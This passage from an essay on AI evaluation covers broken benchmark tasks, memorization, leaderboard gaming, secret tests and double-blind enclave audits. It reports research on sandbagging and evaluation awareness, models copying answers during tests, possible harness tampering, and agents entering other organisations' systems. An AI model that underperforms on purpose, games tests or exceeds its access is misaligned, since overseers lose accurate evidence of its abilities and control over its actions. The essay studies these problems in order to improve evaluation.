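which means that the measurement M and the assumptions A together imply the inference I. Suppose a model passes 60% of the date tasks. If I is "it would pass about 60% of other tasks written to the same recipe", A is fairly modest. If I is "it could look after a calendar library by itself", A has to include that the tasks resemble a maintainer's work and that the hidden tests catch the mistakes a maintainer would care about. Anyone who can't support those assumptions has to settle for a narrower conclusion.

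The most ambitious conclusion drawn from a benchmark score is that a model has some general ability, such as understanding language. Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks presented as measures of such an ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book that supposedly contains everything. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They argue that a benchmark is also finite, and that its tasks could represent a general ability only if they had been chosen systematically or from a theory of that ability.

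A finite benchmark can still be valid. A poll of 1,000 people can represent a country because pollsters know roughly who lives there and can sample from them. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that require understanding language, so nobody can draw a representative sample of them. Raji and colleagues' argument is therefore convincing against claims about general ability but much weaker against a claim like "fixes bugs in popular Python libraries", since somebody could list those bugs and draw a random sample.

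Most benchmark builders don't do enough to support their own claims. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers defined the ability in question, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues use AIME, a maths exam taken without a calculator, as an example of how a convenient source of questions can weaken a benchmark. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

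These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which may be better or worse.

Narrow claims about what a benchmark score means can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and people often take a score of 60% to mean that a model can solve 60% of such problems. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The benchmark's automated score was on average 24 points higher than a score based on what the maintainers would accept.

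METR had already adjusted for strict reviewers. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had previously accepted, so METR would count a 34% acceptance rate for a model's changes as 34/68 = 50%. Without that adjustment, the gap is 35 points. METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code, because some rejections were about style and the models had one attempt with no feedback. The result undermines one interpretation of the score, but people can still use the benchmark to compare models.

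### Broken tasks

SWE-bench tasks have the same form as the date bug, but each comes from a real problem that a programmer has already fixed. The hidden tests include the ones that came with that fix, which is a weakness because the programmer wrote them to check one particular solution.

In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems for faults and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name crashes. In another, the tests cover three bugs,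 only one of which is in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that models tend to fail, which are likely to be flawed more often than the rest. About 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, are in the flawed group. A model that solved every sound problem but couldn't guess the unstated details of the others would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

METR's maintainers got a much more reassuring result. They looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the automated tests had rejected a valid change. The two findings are compatible, because METR took its problems from three projects and didn't seek out the hardest ones. A weak model's failed changes are also usually wrong, regardless of how good the tests are.

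A benchmark can deteriorate without anyone changing it, because faults that hardly mattered at launch end up accounting for most of the differences between the best models. Suppose 16% of the tasks are impossible. A model that solves half of the sound tasks fails 58% of the benchmark, and the impossible tasks account for 28% of its failures. A later model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails about 20% of the benchmark, and the same impossible tasks account for 79% of its failures.

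OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Some tests were too strict, as before. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, and the engineers found this problem more than twice as often as the agents.

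So the faults both raise and lower scores. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If the engineers were right about the 249 broken tasks, only 482 were sound, and the model must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. It could have done this by submitting incomplete fixes, guessing what the tests required, or recalling answers it had seen.

Even mathematics benchmarks, whose problems have right answers, can contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 correction of errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the benchmark, and its problems can take a researcher days.

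| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Correcting FrontierMath raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements. The rebuilt ImageNet test followed the same pattern, in that the rankings were reliable but the scores were not.

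### Training for the test

ImageNet stayed valid through years of reuse, but its models learned from a fixed set of pictures, whereas language models learn from much of the public internet, including the projects that SWE-bench's problems come from.

OpenAI first noticed signs of memorization in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's private reasoning included the fact that the setting had appeared in a later version of the software. Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 points, and the best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months. The scores alone can't show whether that rise came from memorization.

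OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt models from three companies about each problem. GPT-5 was given the answer and had up to 15 rounds of prompts, while another model checked that the prompts didn't reveal too much. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some problems or fixes. Gemini reproduced details of one fix when given only the problem's identification number. The exercise shows that all three had been trained on some of the material, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

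Models can also find answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

A developer can raise a score without the model ever seeing an answer. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A rough way to see why is to split a score into three parts:

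score = general ability + skill specific to this test + luck.

Suppose a developer could spend a month raising a model's benchmark score by 2 points through better general ability, or by 6 points through test-specific skill. If customers and journalists look only at the score, the developer has more reason to choose the second. Once developers start doing this, a 6-point lead that used to be decent evidence of a more capable model may only reflect a month of work on the test.

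Chatbot Arena is a good example of this. On this leaderboard, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent. Visitors send new requests every day, so memorising old ones shouldn't help much.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. This is very close to what Goodhart's law predicts, and some developers are in a better position to exploit the effect. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena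 data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

Companies can also benefit from luck when they choose which score to publish. The Arena let some of them test several versions of a model privately and publish only one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. To measure the effect of chance, they entered the same model twice under different names. It got ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between.

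The ratings had margins of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% margins, the standard error is about 11, and a gap of 17 points between identical models is perfectly ordinary. The expected best of N identical entries is

true rating + c_N × 11,

where c_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two entries and 2.0 for 27. A company that entered one model 27 times and published the best result could therefore expect to gain about 22 points for nothing.

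Meta's versions presumably weren't identical, so choosing the best one may partly have meant choosing a better model. Singh and colleagues didn't have the private ratings, so they couldn't calculate what Meta gained. Several of them disclose that they worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the same leaderboard. Regardless of this affiliation, publishing the best of many attempts biases the score upwards, and readers can't correct for this unless they know how many attempts there were.

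### How quickly tests wear out

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, one of the hardest benchmarks, lasted 14 months. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

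The two Tier 4 scores come from different versions of the test. If the original version would have marked a correct answer wrong on every problem that Epoch later corrected or removed, a perfect model could have scored only 62% on it. These errors make the old scores a bit too low, but they can't explain most of a rise of more than 90 points.

A saturated test no longer separates the best models. Epoch keeps 41 of the 43 remaining Tier 4 problems private, and Astra's score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41. A model much better at mathematics could improve on that by only one problem. The test can still show whether smaller or cheaper models have caught up.

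Epoch AI then turned to unsolved problems. Its *AI in math* announces FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Models can't have memorised the solutions to open problems, because there are none yet. But once a model solves a problem and the proof is public, that problem becomes a poor test for later models. Unsolved problems also have no answer key, so someone has to check each proof. Tests like this are good for finding out whether AI can do new mathematics, but less convenient for comparing ten models every month.

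### Models that recognise a test

The faults described so far do not depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. A model that does recognise a test might also change its behaviour, and in particular it might deliberately do worse, which is called sandbagging.

According to OpenAI, Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform by giving it reason to think that a high score could block its release or lead to training that would remove the skill. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of the samples where the model had a motive to underperform, the reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it thought it was in an alignment evaluation, compared with 0% of the comparison samples.

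GPT-5.5's correct answers show that it has the tested skills, regardless of what it suspected about the test. They are weaker evidence of how it would behave in other tests. It may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have behaved well because it recognised that Apollo was testing its honesty. So evaluation awareness mainly casts doubt on low scores. If a model fails a test of a dangerous skill, and its reasoning shows that it recognised the stakes, the failure is poor evidence that it lacks the skill.

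Common tests could make this worse, since a model has probably read about a famous benchmark and may recognise its usual wording. Apollo's result doesn't test that idea. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, mentions research showing that people can also deliberately make a model sandbag on benchmarks. A developer that wanted to stay below a safety threshold would have a motive to do so.

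### Who finds the faults?

We know about many of these faults because the tests were shared, so the list is a weaker case against common benchmarks than it may seem. Outsiders rarely learn about the faults in a company's private tests.

SWE-bench Pro supports the reply. The day after OpenAI recommended it, a LessWrong user published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many had tests that barely checked the required function. One task came from a project where a bug made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The project later fixed the bug, but the benchmark had copied the old tests, so a correct solution would fail.

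OpenAI withdrew its recommendation more than four months later. Meanwhile, a commenter on the LessWrong post had audited the whole benchmark, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reported this to the maintainers, who did not reply. Outsiders had found the problem within a day, but only a large developer's audit changed the official advice.

Users can also repair a benchmark themselves, as Anthropic did with the CritPt physics problems. Each repair may be sensible, but after a few of them laboratories would be running different tests under the same name.

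FrontierMath is a counterexample to the reply, because its owner found the errors even though outsiders can read only 12 of its 338 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out a month later. Once it had noticed the errors, Epoch acted much faster than the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, but by then Tier 4 had been in use for ten months and the lower tiers for longer. If the problems had been public, any mathematician who doubted an answer could have complained, but the problems would also have leaked into training data.

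OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, has exclusive access to part of it, so it could inspect problems that its competitors couldn't. SWE-bench Verified's tasks were public, but OpenAI still took 18 months to publish its second audit, and other people had documented some of the faults earlier. Open tasks let outsiders find mistakes, but someone still has to look for them, and the benchmark's owner has to respond.

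Checking benchmarks for faults is getting cheaper. Epoch, OpenAI and the LessWrong author all used AI models to do it, and OpenAI notes that this makes it practical to catch problems that were once too expensive to find. But the models can miss faults too, as OpenAI's agents did with lenient tests.

Access to a benchmark's tasks doesn't reveal every fault. METR's study of maintainers was possible because Epoch had published the models' changes as well as their scores. Singh and colleagues had to collect thousands of comparisons from Chatbot Arena to discover its private entries. OpenAI recognised GPT-5.2's memory of "edit_only" by reading its private reasoning, and Apollo needed the same kind of access to detect evaluation awareness. Outsiders can find flaws in a test if they have a copy of the tasks, but they often need the developer's cooperation to check whether a sound test measures a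 particular model correctly.

### Fixed tests, new tests and a mixture

Evaluators could respond to these problems by keeping one test for many years, replacing the tasks regularly, or using a varied set of tests.

A fixed test makes it easy to compare this year's models with last year's, and it gives people time to find its faults. But over time its tasks leak, developers learn to do well on it, and strong models reach the maximum score. It is most useful while the best models still score far below the maximum and the answers are hard to obtain.

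New tasks solve the problem of memorised answers. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks unpublished and note that software can generate fresh ones for some kinds of problem. But new tasks also bring faults that haven't been found yet. SWE-bench Pro was supposed to replace SWE-bench Verified, but about 30% of its tasks turned out to be broken, compared with at least 16% in Verified. A new set may also be easier or harder than the old one, so evaluators have to run the same models on both, as METR did when it changed its task suite. And developers can still target a benchmark with fresh questions if they can learn what the questions are usually like, as the Arena shows.

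A portfolio of benchmarks is harder to target than a single benchmark. Suppose a developer uses test-specific training to gain 20 points on one of five benchmarks for the same skill. The average rises by only 4 points, and the one unusually high score gives readers reason to be suspicious. A portfolio that covers several skills can also show differences that are not visible in a single number. In September 2026, Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's capability index overall (166 to 164) but lower in software engineering (164 to 167).

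The tests in a portfolio should have different weaknesses, though. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both took their tasks and tests from the history of software projects, so they shared a weakness, and a good score on both would have been less reassuring than it looked. It would be better to combine one of them with tasks that programmers wrote specifically for testing and with maintainers' reviews of a smaller sample.

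The most sensible arrangement is probably a set of benchmarks that keeps a few old tasks for comparison over time and replaces the rest on a schedule. This costs more than a single benchmark, mainly because experts have to write and check the new tasks. It also fails if each developer can wait until after testing to choose which results to publish, since picking the best of five benchmarks raises a score much as picking the best of 27 entries does. Developers would have to commit to the list of benchmarks before they test the model, as CAISI did before it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

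## Can a method be public if its tests and models are secret?

Even a developer that commits to its benchmarks in advance has to decide who may see the tasks, and there are decent reasons to show them to almost nobody. Published tasks get into training data, as happened with SWE-bench. Some tests are also dangerous to publish. A question about how to fix a failed step in growing a virus, published with its answer, could help the people evaluators are worried about. Separately, developers want to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone who had them run a copy.

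The two kinds of secrecy conflict when an outsider wants to run a hidden test on a closed model. If the evaluator sends the questions through the developer's ordinary interface, the developer receives them as plain text. It can promise not to keep them, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. The alternative is for the developer to hand over the model's weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark. According to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), most outside testers can only send inputs and look at outputs.

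It seems that either the tests leak or nobody outside can check them. But scientists have often called their work public while letting very few people observe it.

### Boyle's air-pump

In 1658 and 1659, Robert Hooke and an instrument maker built an air-pump for Robert Boyle, a rich English natural philosopher. A piston drew the air out of a large glass globe. Boyle published 43 experiments with the pump in 1660. In *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of their book about Boyle's quarrel with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, Shapin and Schaffer (1985) ask how Boyle got other people to accept the results as facts.

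Boyle's first answer was to have witnesses. He thought it was not enough for one man to see a result, and compared this to a murder trial, where it took two witnesses to convict and two were enough. The Royal Society, London's new scientific society, had the pump brought to its meeting rooms. Hooke's rules for its register of experiments called for several of those present to sign the record. For important or doubtful experiments, Boyle also named his witnesses and stated their qualifications.

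Most readers would never attend a meeting, so Boyle wrote for them too. Shapin, in *Pump and Circumstance*, calls his technique virtual witnessing. The report contains so much detail that readers can picture an experiment they didn't see. In one experiment, Boyle stood a tube of mercury in a dish inside the globe. Air pressure normally held the column up at about 29 inches. As he pumped the air out, the mercury fell, but it stopped about an inch above the dish, which Boyle attributed to a small leak. In another, he expected two smooth marble discs stuck together to separate when he pumped the air out. They didn't, and he attributed this to the leak as well.

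Boyle published the second result even though the experiment had failed. Readers could then see that he was using one leak to explain both why one experiment had nearly worked and why another hadn't worked at all, and Hobbes used the failure to criticize him. Critics can't examine an evaluation this way if the evaluator publishes only the final score.

Boyle also thought experimenters should criticize each other's findings but not each other's characters, and should avoid questions that no experiment could settle. Philosophers had argued for centuries about whether a true vacuum could exist, and Boyle refused to take part. He used "vacuum" to mean a space with almost no air in it, which people on both sides could accept. Evaluators do something similar when they agree that a model passes 60% of the date tasks and leave aside whether it understands leap years.

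But this public was very small. Few people could afford a pump, as Boyle could because his father was the Earl of Cork. Going by Shapin and Schaffer's list, there were between four and seven pumps in the world during the 1660s. Hobbes denied that the Society's rooms were a public place. Boyle's written procedure also left out the recipe for the cement that sealed the top of the globe, and his results depended on that seal.

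Boyle met the four conditions fairly well in publishing his procedure and badly in letting outsiders carry it out. But the main obstacles were that his pump was expensive and hard to build, and a determined rival could still get one, as the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens did in 1661. Nobody can copy a secret test or a closed model just by spending more money, so Boyle's example is a better defense of having few witnesses than of secrecy.

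### Who has to be able to criticise?

In a 1942 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science, two of which bear on secret tests. The first is that findings belong to everyone. A discoverer gets recognition but doesn't own the result, and Merton considered secrecy the opposite of this norm. He mentions Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist who left much of his work unpublished. Scientists admired Cavendish's talent and perhaps his modesty, but Merton thought the modesty misplaced because Cavendish should have shared his results. The second norm is organised scepticism, which means that scientists withhold judgement on a claim until they have examined it by agreed standards, no matter who makes it.

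A hidden benchmark breaks the first norm. It can still satisfy the second if sceptics can examine it, but Merton's essay doesn't specify how many sceptics are enough or who they should be. The philosopher Helen Longino gives more guidance in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), where she argues that criticism makes a community's claims objective, but only if the community meets four criteria.

A government institute could write a test of 200 questions on handling dangerous viruses and show it to twelve outside biologists who have signed an agreement not to reveal the questions.

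1. **Venues.** There must be recognised places for criticism. The twelve could have a closed meeting and a restricted journal. Everyone else could criticise only the general description of the test.
2. **Uptake.** The community must change its views in response to good criticism. If the biologists find ten wrong answers, the institute has to correct them and recalculate old scores. Publishing the tasks doesn't guarantee this, as the unanswered report of faults in SWE-bench Pro showed.
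3. **Shared standards.** Critics and authors need some common standards to appeal to. The institute can publish these in full, for example that two experts must agree on every answer without seeing each other's work. Such a rule contains no virology.
4. **Tempered equality of authority.** People should get a hearing because of the quality of their arguments, and money or position shouldn't decide. "Tempered" allows for differences in expertise, so a virologist's opinion of a virology question can count for more than a lawyer's. This is the hardest criterion for a secret test, because whoever grants access also chooses the critics.

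The institute could invite only friendly biologists, and outside readers couldn't tell. OpenAI's exclusive access to part of FrontierMath raised a similar problem.

A small group can therefore do much of what Longino asks, as long as its members sometimes disagree and the owner of the test doesn't pick them all. But the public can't judge the questions, so it has to judge the group. Boyle's practice suggests publishing who the critics were, what qualified them, how many questions they objected to, and what the institute did about each objection.

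### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, five organisations reported a way for an outsider to test a closed model without either side showing the other its secrets. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, ran one evaluation, using prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own prompts. OpenMined, another non-profit, provided PySyft, the open-source software they used to coordinate the work.

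This approach depends on a secure enclave, a computer whose chips keep its memory encrypted so that even the company operating it can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements that outsiders can verify. As each layer of software loads, the enclave calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. The enclave then signs the list of hashes and sends it out to show what software it is running, a process called attestation.

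Trask and colleagues, who come from all five organisations, set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One of the two starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch it off but gets no other privileges.
3. Each party asks for the signed hashes and checks that the enclave is running the software they expect.
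4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party can upload a dummy version of its model or benchmark for the other to practise on.
5. Each party uploads its real material, and may black out trade secrets in the code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
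7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whoever the parties chose beforehand.

The sixth step lets AVERI confirm that Google's code won't copy its prompts, even though Google doesn't want AVERI to read all of that code. A long program consists of many elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and no single operation is a trade secret. If AVERI knows that the hidden part only performs operations such as addition and multiplication, it doesn't need to know their order.

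For AVERI's run, the prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered topics such as chemical and biological hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The weights and the encrypted prompts went into an enclave with a single graphics chip on Google's cloud service. The enclave returned the model's answers in encrypted form. AVERI decrypted them, and its staff graded them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

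According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale numbers, and nobody published a score for the model. AVERI took no payment for the work. The pilot therefore showed the public a method but no measurement of the model. It mostly tested behaviour rather than capability, since AILuminate checks whether a model will produce harmful content, but the same steps would work for a set of capability questions.

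### Would it work for a large model?

Flash-Lite was an easy case. Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family, and it had been on general release for over a year. The pilot was still a big advance on the 2024 trial by Anthropic and UK AISI, which used the tiny public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. But the largest models run on many chips, and a pilot on one chip can't show that the design works for them.

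In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such techniques needed to become much more efficient before they would be viable for frontier models. Later measurements are more encouraging. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that researchers ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight chips in an enclave. Encryption slowed ordinary use by about 7%. The slowdown was about 33% when the researchers also recorded the model's internal activity, mainly because the recording tool made the processor and the graphics chips exchange far more messages, each of which the enclave encrypts.

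McCann-Sayles and Verma work for the company that sells the enclave service, so an independent measurement of the slowdown would be useful. But a one-third slowdown would lengthen a 20-hour test to about 27 hours, which a serious evaluator could accept. Trask and colleagues think legal agreements and code review are now the main burden. This fits the pilot, which needed only modest computing but required five organisations to agree on the terms.

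In March 2026, the US government's CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential, including for reasons of national security. They plan to use the results for voluntary standards. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), which announced the agreement, doesn't report any completed evaluation.

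### What does the attestation prove?

The announcement *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is roughly true of the design, but the pilot relied on more trust than the sentence suggests.

An enclave is meant to protect its users from the cloud company, unless that company and the chip manufacturer work together against them. In the pilot, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, so AVERI's prompts needed protection from Google. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report. Some of Google's code used proprietary functions that AVERI couldn't inspect or match against the approved list. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system from its source to check that the hashes matched, so the hashes could show that the software hadn't changed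 but not what it did.

Trask and colleagues disclose all of these gaps, and AVERI accepted the known limits on code inspection. Because of the gaps, AVERI still had to trust Google, though much less than if it had sent the prompts through the ordinary interface. None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts.

Attestation can also have unnoticed gaps. The security company Trail of Bits found 28 problems in another enclave system, which WhatsApp uses for private AI requests (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). One problem was that the system loaded some settings after it had taken the fingerprint of its code, so a malicious insider could have used those settings to load other software without changing the fingerprint.

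In tests of dangerous cyber skills, detecting a model that tampers with its harness would require checks that continue during the test. The enclave that Trask and colleagues describe hashes software as it loads, and they warn that someone with access could change the code afterward. This is a reason to doubt their speculation that if a model tampered with its harness, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would shut down at once.

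If everything works as designed, the two parties know which software ran and that neither saw the other's secret. They don't know whether the test is valid, because the enclave will apply an answer key even if it is wrong. In AVERI's run, the signed record also didn't cover the grading, because people did it after the answers had left the enclave. The record also wouldn't show whether a developer had gone through ten confidential evaluations and talked about only the best one.

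The parties also don't know that the tested model is the one customers use. McCann-Sayles and Verma claim that enclaves let auditors be sure they have the correct weights, but this is true only if the auditor has something to compare them with. The developer could publish a hash of the weights it tests and then prove that its public service runs weights with the same hash. A different model would have a different hash. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose and prototype a similar system that lets users verify that they are dealing with a compliant model. Trask and colleagues describe no such link to Google's public service.

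A comparison of the tested and public versions of a model would have to cover the whole system, because the public version may have different filters, instructions or tools even if the weights are identical. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came from one model in two harnesses.

### Designs for a partly secret test

Double-blind evaluation is one of several ways to keep part of a test secret. The table compares four designs against the conditions for a public method, assuming that each works as intended.

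| Design | Procedure published | Outsiders can carry it out | Independent results agree | Outsiders can find and correct mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published sample, hidden remainder | Yes | On the sample | They can check on the sample | In the sample, with hints about the rest |
| Trusted custodian | Usually | No | Only if a second custodian runs the test | Only if the custodian lets them in |
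| Delayed release | Yes | After release | They can check after release | After release, perhaps too late |
| Public procedure, confidential content | Yes | If the owners of the model and the test agree | If two evaluators use the same content | In the software, but not in the questions |

**A published sample** gives newcomers examples to learn from, which Kuhn thought essential to a field. It can also reveal faults in the benchmark. FrontierMath originally had an error rate of 42%, and outsiders can read 12 of its problems. If those 12 had been drawn at random, the chance that all were sound would have been 0.58¹² ≈ 0.1%, so a careful check would almost certainly have found an error. But unless the sample is drawn at random, the benchmark's owner can choose its best problems, which makes the benchmark look better than it is.

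Comparing a model's scores on the public and hidden tasks can also help detect leaks. If a model scores 75% on 50 public tasks and 60% on 200 hidden ones, it may have seen the public tasks in training. The standard error of such a gap is about 7 points if the tasks are independent, so a 15-point gap is suspicious unless the public tasks were easier to begin with.

**A trusted custodian** keeps the test and runs it on everyone's models, as the referee did in DARPA's speech contests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) takes its ARC-AGI-2 results from ARC Prize, which tested the model on an unpublished set, but Google calculated its own score for Humanity's Last Exam. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a new service from NIST, a US government agency, that tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment, beginning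 with images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

If one laboratory acts as custodian of the secret tests and runs them on every model, the scores are more comparable. This doesn't show whether another laboratory would get the same scores, and everyone depends on the custodian to notice its own mistakes. If the custodian tests closed models through their owners' interfaces, the owners also receive the questions. Running the models in a secure enclave, which isolates the computation from the owners, would help keep the questions secret.

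Under **delayed release**, the evaluator uses the tasks in secret for a year or two and then publishes them with the models' answers. On the first day it can publish a hash of the file with all the tasks, so that readers can later confirm that nobody changed them. The hardest part of FrontierMath lasted only 14 months, so evaluators might lose little by publishing old tasks. But critics would find a faulty answer key long after the developer had used the score to justify a release. And a recipe for a dangerous virus would still be dangerous after two years, so this design suits only tests that are secret because of contamination.

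Double-blind evaluation is a public procedure with confidential content. Everyone can read the rules and the software, and only the questions and model weights stay hidden. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a simpler protocol for sensitive subjects, which needs no enclave. Experts publish the questions but replace each correct answer with a hash. Anyone can then put a question to a model, calculate the hash of its answer, and check whether it matches the published one.

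This does well on the second condition, because the tester needs nobody's permission. But the answer has to be short and exact, since a correct answer in different words would have a different hash. Short answers are also easy to guess. If the answer is one of 10,000 known chemicals, an attacker can hash all of them. Even if the experts choose a slow method that takes one second per guess, this takes less than three hours. The questions themselves could also give useful hints to someone planning harm.

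The best design depends on why the test is secret. For ordinary coding or mathematics tests, evaluators could publish a random sample of the questions and release the rest later, which would come fairly close to a public method. A hazardous test needs a custodian and a group of critics who can see the questions. Ideally, the test's owner would not choose the critics. If the model is also closed, the custodian can run the test in a secure enclave.

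All of these designs could still allow comparisons between laboratories. AVERI and Singapore's institute tested the same model but used different prompts, so we can't tell from their results whether two evaluators would agree. MLCommons could give two evaluators the same reserve prompts, have each run and grade them separately in its own enclave, and publish how far apart the scores were without revealing the questions.

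## Who should set common evaluation standards, and what should they require?

If MLCommons gave two evaluators the same hidden prompts, someone would still have to decide how closely their scores should match, who may see the scores, and whether a bad result can delay a release. By December 2026, AI companies, independent evaluators and governments had all proposed ways to settle these questions. It isn't obvious why the companies would want a common standard, since it limits what experts can do in their own work.

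### Distrust as a reason for standards

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts adopt strict numerical rules mainly when powerful outsiders distrust their judgement. In 1853, a British parliamentary committee looked for a uniform way to check whether life insurance companies were sound. The actuaries replied that no formula could replace a skilled actuary, and they mostly kept their discretion. The US Army Corps of Engineers came under more pressure. A 1936 law required the benefits of its flood-control projects to exceed the costs, and rival agencies, railways and power companies attacked its figures. Federal agencies then spent years working out common rules for cost-benefit analysis. Porter argues that these rules came more from the conflicts than from any wish among the engineers for more exact answers.

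Some of this fits 2026 well. OpenAI's agents had got into other organisations' systems, including an Australian government health website. Democratic victories in the November midterm elections and growing public concern made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the White House also told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

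But Porter explains why experts accept fixed rules of calculation, and the companies have mostly not offered such rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that a proposal from OpenAI describes pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law, far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the organisations that would do the assessing. A company that wants one set of national rules instead of fifty sets of state rules has a reason to support standards even if everyone trusts it.

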